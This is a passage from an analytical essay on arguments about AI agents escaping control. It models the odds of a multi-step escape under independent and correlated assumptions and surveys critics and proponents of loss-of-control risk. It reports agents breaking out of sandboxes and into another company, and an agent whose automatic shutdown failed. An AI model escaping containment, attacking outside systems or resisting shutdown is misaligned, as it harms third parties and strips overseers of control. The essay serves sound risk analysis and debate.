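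They had also expected that agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended situations. The July agents were both dangerous and ineffective, since they broke into another company but learned little that helped them.

Since the summer, the motive objection has reappeared as a complaint about the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls it one of those "unhelpful anthropomorphisms" that make good headlines and obscure important issues. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, written with Nobel Suhendra, rejects the word but adds that AIs still pose risks. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) keeps "rogue" in its title but treats the case as a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure to be expected in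 a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly.

These writers are right that "rogue" suggests a rebellion for which there is little evidence. But the alternative, a normal accident, should not be comforting. Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable in some systems however careful the operators, so one can happen again without any human or AI intending it.

### Multiplying the probabilities

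Cegłowski distrusts people who reach "preposterous conclusions from a long chain of abstract reasoning". Simple arithmetic seems to justify him. Suppose that each of the five steps in the escape argument has a 50% chance of success and that the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells you nothing about the others. The chance that all five succeed is:

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031, or about 3%

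Someone who believes the argument can do arithmetic too. If the AI has three independent routes, each with that 3% chance, then the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − 0.031)³ ≈ 0.09, or about 9%

With a hundred independent attempts, it becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96, or about 96%

The sceptic's 3% and the believer's 96% are calculated from the same invented 50% and differ only in the number of attempts. Both calculations also assume independence, which is unlikely to hold.

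Suppose an AI is equally likely to be highly capable, with a 90% chance of success at every step, or not, with a 10% chance at every step. To an observer who doesn't know which, each step considered alone has a 50% chance of success. But the steps are correlated, because success at one makes it more likely that the AI is the capable kind. After the AI completes the first step, its chance of completing the second rises from 50% to 82%.

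| Number of attempts | Chance of escape if everything is independent | Chance of escape if it all depends on how capable the AI is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 30% |
| 3 | 9% | 47% |
| 100 | 96% | 50% |

The correlation makes a single attempt about ten times as likely to succeed, so the sceptic's 3% was far too low. It also nearly halves the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. A capable AI would almost certainly escape within a hundred attempts, but repeated attempts would hardly help an incapable one.

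Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a failed attempt may alert defenders, who then close that route to all later attempts. Both effects make the 96% too high. A success can help other copies, as it did at Hugging Face in July, and this can push the true figure up. The answer depends mostly on how the steps and attempts are connected, so multiplying probabilities alone can't settle the dispute.

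There is also no reason to give every step the same probability. Agents have already found ways to affect the world outside their containers, while no model passed the simple identity check in RepliBench. Averaging the five probabilities would hide which steps people disagree about.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more basic problem with such figures in *AI as Normal Technology*. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and the 2% reflected the astronomers' ignorance of it, which further measurements removed. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects events that nobody can foresee, so more observation now would not remove much of the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if further research might show that it is zero, and they include catastrophe from an AI with the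 wrong goals among such risks.

The last column of the table shows this kind of uncertainty. Most of the 50% comes from not knowing which kind of AI we have, and tests could help us find out. The AI Futures Project objects to making speculative risks a lower priority. The asteroid example supports part of that objection, since astronomers took the 2% seriously enough to keep measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a high priority, so the two sides disagree less about research than about whether to take costly precautions before the results are in.

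Kelly also draws on asteroids, arguing that the chance of a superhuman AI is greater than zero and worth some attention, but shouldn't govern policy on everything else, just as the chance of an asteroid strike doesn't govern city planning. That was a reasonable view of a remote possibility in 2017, but it is harder to apply to agents that have already broken into other people's systems, whether or not superintelligence is likely.

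### How the critics' case has changed since July 2026

Some sceptics have not changed their views. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, suggests in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that the AI companies' uncertain finances should probably have been the AI story of the summer. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) reports that some security experts consider the risks real but think familiar cybersecurity and policy measures can largely control them.

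Kapoor and Narayanan have revised their position in more detail. They describe a split between AI safety researchers, who mostly treat the incidents as a failure to give models the right goals, and security professionals, who mostly blame companies for neglecting basic precautions. They agree with the security professionals about the main cause and think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But they don't think thirty-year-old security methods will be enough for agents that keep improving.

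They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity because they had underplayed how uneven its abilities are. This complicates the older objection that intelligence has no single scale. Kelly used unevenness as a reason not to expect a machine that beats us at everything, but it also let hacking ability improve faster than other skills, so there was less warning than a general measure of intelligence might suggest.

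These critics still reject the larger assumption that an agent outside its operators' control is inherently catastrophic. They want people to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and build defences against each. They expect additional spending on control to bring more benefit than additional spending on alignment, the attempt to give models the right goals. They would also make companies liable for what their agents do.

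80,000 Hours takes the opposite view of the same events in *'Warning shots' for AI*. The organisation gives career advice and has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. It writes that once-theoretical arguments are "now being borne out by reality". It concedes that the incidents have done little damage so far, but thinks losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.

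Events have confirmed that agents with ordinary goals can leave a sandbox and attack outsiders. The claims that agents can support themselves financially or survive a shutdown are not yet confirmed, and critics can fairly ask for evidence. The AI Futures Project's remaining complaint is that control without alignment isn't sufficient. OpenAI's slow shutdown of an agent in September gives that complaint some support, because the automatic stop failed even though the monitoring worked.
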